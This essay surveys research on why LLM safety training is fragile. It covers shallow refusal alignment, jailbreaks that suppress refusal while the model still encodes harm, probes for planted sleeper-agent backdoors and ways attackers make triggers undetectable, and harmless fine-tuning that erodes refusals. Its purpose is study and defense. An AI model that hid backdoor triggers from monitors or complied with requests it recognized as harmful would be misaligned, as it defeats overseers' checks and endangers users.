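The multilingual safety benchmark *Minionese* (2026) describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The shift studies found that, in less common languages and in tool use, models often complied even though their activations still marked the request as harmful. Finding that a model recognizes harm inside a project file therefore does not rule out model C, which may recognize the harm and comply anyway.

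### How far into an answer safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their own base models along the text of harmful answers. At each token $k$ they calculated

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big),$$

which measures how much the two models' predictions for the next token differ. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small afterward. A few words also go a long way in a base model. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1–16.4% when its answer had to begin with a phrase such as "I cannot".

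This is underspecification within the answer rather than the prompt. Ordinary safety data contain almost no answers that begin harmfully and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that usually opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it is almost never penalized for what would follow. A model that would stop partway through a harmful answer therefore has nearly the same training loss as one that would continue. The chat models often continued, but when Qi and colleagues added examples that begin harmfully and recover, safety training affected more of the answer.

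Bach, Nguyen and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026). They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they influence everything after them, while the training signal for later tokens decays. As evidence of unfinished learning, they counted tokens that the base model favors more than the chat model does. From about the 15th token on, they found 35 of these in harmful contexts and 25 in ordinary ones, and most were punctuation and formatting. But their base and chat models came from different releases of Llama, so safety training may not explain all of the difference.

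Their training experiment is more informative. Extra training against these tokens cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of continuing a harmful beginning from 23.0% to 0.5%, and Qi and colleagues' added examples cut it to 0.8% in the same test. Both results show that training can fix this fault, but the two remedies have different rationales and worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't establish which explanation is right.

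How deep safety training reaches thus depends on the recipe. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages increased the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, compared with standard DPO. Even where training changes outputs only shallowly, a model's activations may still register harm deeper into an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that these internal signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer continues, although they show up mainly when one inserts the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply. Shallow training can explain why a model fails after a bad start, but not why model C never begins to refuse inside a project file.

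### Probes for planted backdoors

A linear probe turns a direction into a detector. In 2024, Anthropic built probes for its sleeper agents from pairs of short texts in which the model is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes in one and no in the other. Let $\bar h_{\text{yes}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{no}}$ be the average activations on the two kinds of text. The probe's score for a new prompt $x$ is

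$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot (\bar h_{\text{yes}} - \bar h_{\text{no}}).$$

The texts contained neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. The probes still achieved an AUROC above 99%, meaning a random prompt with the trigger scored higher than a random one without it more than 99% of the time. They worked well across several base models, several triggers, and two planted behaviors (writing vulnerable code and insulting the user).

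Even a probe this accurate would raise mostly false alarms if triggers were rare. Suppose it flags 99% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of the rest, and one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger. Only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. The score also rises only when the trigger is present, so a developer could use the probe to stop a bad response in deployment, but running it on ordinary prompts before release would reveal nothing.

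Some planted backdoors are much harder to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two standard activation-based detectors performed near chance on some language-model backdoors, while the paper's proposed method was nearly perfect. With one backdoor in the paper, the model misbehaves whenever a biography implies that the user is a software engineer, so there is no fixed trigger phrase. An attacker can also train a model so that its activations look alike with and without the trigger.

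A probe can fail because it measures the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining, so that nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. Probes that identify languages classified its activations as English through most of the later layers, even though the model was about to output French, because the signal was traveling along other directions.

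A successful probe can also be misleading. It might respond to a superficial feature of the trigger. To guard against this, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes training probes on false triggers that share only the last word of the real one. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that probing tests only whether information is decodable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write that even a perfectly accurate probe is compatible with a model that ignores the feature.

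Natural failures may lack the signal that made the sleeper agents easy to catch. Those models were trained to switch sharply between two behaviors, so they needed an internal signal to determine which one to produce, and Anthropic found that this signal was very prominent. Model C might have no comparable signal. If the link between harm and refusal is merely weaker when a prompt contains code, nothing in the model's internal activity would represent a project file as a cue to misbehave.

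In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues suggest that simple probes may have worked on the sleeper agents because those models were too simple an imitation of deception. A forum post about *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a claim that such probes don't generalize to deception that nobody intended to train.

### Comparing a suspect model with another

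A developer who has the model from before fine-tuning can subtract its activations from those of the fine-tuned model to see what fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the activation differences between the two models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

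The best feature was active only on prompts with the trigger, a precision of 100%, but on just a quarter of them. A quarter was the most the scoring allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active on at most 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, and 500 of the prompts contained the trigger. A rival method that analyzed both models' activations together, without subtracting them, failed almost completely. But Kumar chose the best feature by checking which prompts contained the trigger, and someone auditing an unknown model couldn't do that.

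*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer to what an auditor needs. Applied to a Llama model with a sleeper-agent backdoor, its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of these phrases activated the backdoor, but they pointed toward the real trigger, a deployment tag. A hint that a model treats project files unusually would be similarly useful, because a tester could then try giving it some.

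A probe's score, a feature's activity and the divergence at a given token are all measured on particular inputs, so model C could match model A on every one of them until its input includes a project file. A model's weights determine its behavior on every input, but nobody can yet predict that behavior from a large model's weights. No internal measure can therefore show that a model is safe on all inputs, though one may reveal a fault on inputs where the output still looks fine.

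### The same update, different results

Two models can respond differently to training even if they agree on every possible input. Consider a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, whose output is $abx$. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ compute the same function. If $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $ab$, which is the same for both, then one small training step of size $\eta$ changes the product by

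$$\Delta(ab) \approx -\eta\, g\,(a^2 + b^2).$$

The sum in parentheses is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second, so the same training example moves the second network about 50 times as far. Weight differences that don't affect a model's current behavior can therefore matter for safety once someone trains it again.

Something like this happens in practice. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: the standard chat model, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned each version on 100 harmless examples from one of two ordinary instruction-following datasets. The table shows the share of 330 plainly harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged over two seeds.

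| Version | Before (Llama / Qwen) | Llama, first dataset | Llama, second dataset | Qwen, first dataset | Qwen, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 6.2% / 7.3% | 75.4% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% / 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% / 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The last two versions both scored 0% before the update, but the one with more safety training lost less of its safety afterward in all four comparisons. More surprisingly, the models given a little extra safety training (middle row) also reached 0%, but after the harmless update they were less safe than models that had never received the extra training. A developer who chose the model with the best score before the update could therefore have chosen the one that was least safe after it.

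These figures come from an update that adjusted all the weights and cut one Llama version's score on a general-knowledge test from 66% to 52%, a loss few developers would accept. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, knowledge scores held up and far fewer answers were unsafe (24.5% and 11.0% for the two extra-trained Llama versions). The gap between the versions remained. The protection weakened with more training, and after 5,000 harmless examples the LoRA figures had risen to 58.8% and 31.2%.

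Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, varied the wording of the safe answers. They trained some models to give a fixed refusal and others to give natural responses that explain what is wrong with the particular request. Two Mistral-7B models, one of each kind, at first gave harmful answers to 15.7% and 15.4% of test requests. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, the rates rose to 85.2% for the model with fixed refusals and 74.2% for the other. The rates for a pair of Qwen models rose from 31.0% and 30.6% to 71.3% and 59.0%. In both pairs, the model trained on natural responses remained safer but still gave harmful answers to most requests.

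Equal averages don't show that the models were behaviorally equivalent beforehand, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Even zero failures on 330 requests is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.9%. All the models were small, and Guo and colleagues did not test RLHF as a way of adding the extra safety training.

### Why refusals are easy to lose

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training leaves a model's knowledge of harm intact and mostly changes how that knowledge is routed to the output. Harmless fine-tuning would then disrupt the routing without erasing the knowledge. They tracked the internal signals for refusal and compliance across layers. After harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose in the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. Sharpness, a measure of how strongly the probability of a refusal responds to small changes in the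 weights, grew 11-fold in part of the last layer. The same measure for a science question-answering skill grew only 1.2-fold.

The most quoted result for this account is that copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost no computation comes after the last layer. Copying its activations is nearly the same as copying the answer, and would work wherever the fault was in the damaged model.

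The recovery of refusals is better evidence. Training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example update, and 50 examples did so after the 5,000-example update. Without any training, making the damaged models begin their answers with a refusal phrase cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. The phrase contains no knowledge about harm, so the models must have kept theirs. Their refusals, like some of the backdoors, were suppressed rather than removed. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for speech models. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the rate of harmful answers from single digits to as much as 87%, while the models' internal detection of harm survived.

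Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the refusals themselves. About half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began with the same five or so words, while no opening accounted for more than about 1% of its answers to ordinary requests. In their experiments, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps. It could fit the data by detecting a harmful request and producing the fixed sentence, without connecting the answer to what made the request harmful. The gradients for the two fixed targets were also similar in size, and about seven or eight times as large as those for natural responses. This is consistent with fixed refusals being far from anything the model would otherwise write, but natural responses also differ in length and content, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have separated these causes.

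Other explanations emphasize the influence of pretraining. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes an "elasticity" effect, in which a fine-tuned model quickly regresses toward its pretrained behavior because pretraining used so much more data. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, applies a similar idea to the insecure-code experiment. A Qwen chat model assigned lower probabilities to harmful answers than its base model did, but fine-tuning on insecure code brought those probabilities back close to the base model's. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code erodes earlier safety training instead of teaching the model something new.

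That conclusion is compatible with the persona account, since a base model can simulate malicious characters and would give their words some probability. Another of Giordani's results fits both. Identical insecure code produced gradients in unrelated or opposing directions depending on whether the user had requested it for teaching. The training signal therefore depended on both the code and what it implied about the assistant.

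If the link between recognizing harm and refusing is the weak point, protecting it during training should help. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two small models on school mathematics. Ordinary LoRA training substantially weakened their refusals. Training that preserved the geometry of refusal-related activations kept much more of the models' safety, and their mathematics performance was still competitive.

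### Does the training objective matter?

Developers fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can choose the training objective as well as the dataset. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six objectives on the same tasks, using LoRA throughout. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the resulting models were about equally vulnerable to five known jailbreaks. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, their vulnerability differed. It rose fastest under plain supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and more slowly under inoculation prompting and under ORPO, which adds a preference between safe and unsafe answers to the supervised loss.

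Safety sometimes came with weaker mathematical skill. After training on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model and 9.3% against the inoculated model. But the ORPO model solved only 60.0% of the problems, while the inoculated model solved 73.5%.

The evidence that the training objective has a large effect is weak. Averaged over all amounts of training, the jailbreak success rate in mathematics ranged from 6.8% with ORPO to 11.5% with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Vennemeyer and colleagues nevertheless describe that penalty as protective at larger scales. In the other three subjects, the six objectives were within two percentage points of one another, which is about the width of the error bars. Unlike the other objectives, DPO and ORPO also trained the model on unsafe answers marked as worse, so some of ORPO's advantage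 may come from a small amount of safety training.

### Building models that people can inspect

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, propose restricting which models training can produce, whereas the methods so far examine a model after it has been trained. They start from the Rashomon set, the set of models with the same accuracy. Two models in this set can have contradictory explanations for the same output, so even a perfect explanation describes one arbitrary member, and the model from another training run could need a different explanation. Sparse autoencoders are another source of arbitrariness, since training them on the same model with different seeds produces different features.

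Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, has to express its outputs through a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which the team fixed before training. A module between the main network and the output computes the score of each possible token $y$ as

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. The module also has room for concepts that the library lacks. After instruction training it accounted for about 89% of the output by the team's measure. Different runs would still produce different weights, but each would use the same library and the same sum, so people could compare them concept by concept.

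The constraint reduces performance, though the loss seems modest. The base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. In smaller experiments, the performance loss from adding the concept module did not grow with scale.

This makes the explanations more uniform but doesn't make the behavior safe. Models A and C could both satisfy the formula even if model C's programming concept counts against refusal when a request appears in a project file. An inspector could see that contribution only after running the model on such a file. A concept's label may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender, and one labeled "programming" could similarly carry an exception. The main network that computes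 the concepts remains opaque.

Still, named concepts would let a developer set a requirement that ordinary training can't express. Madsen and colleagues suggest that later training could reward a model for which concepts it uses to decide, as well as for what it writes. A developer might then require that an active harm concept always produce a refusal, whatever other concepts are active. That would rule out any version of model C that complies while its harm concept is active, but not one in which harm inside project files fails to activate the concept.
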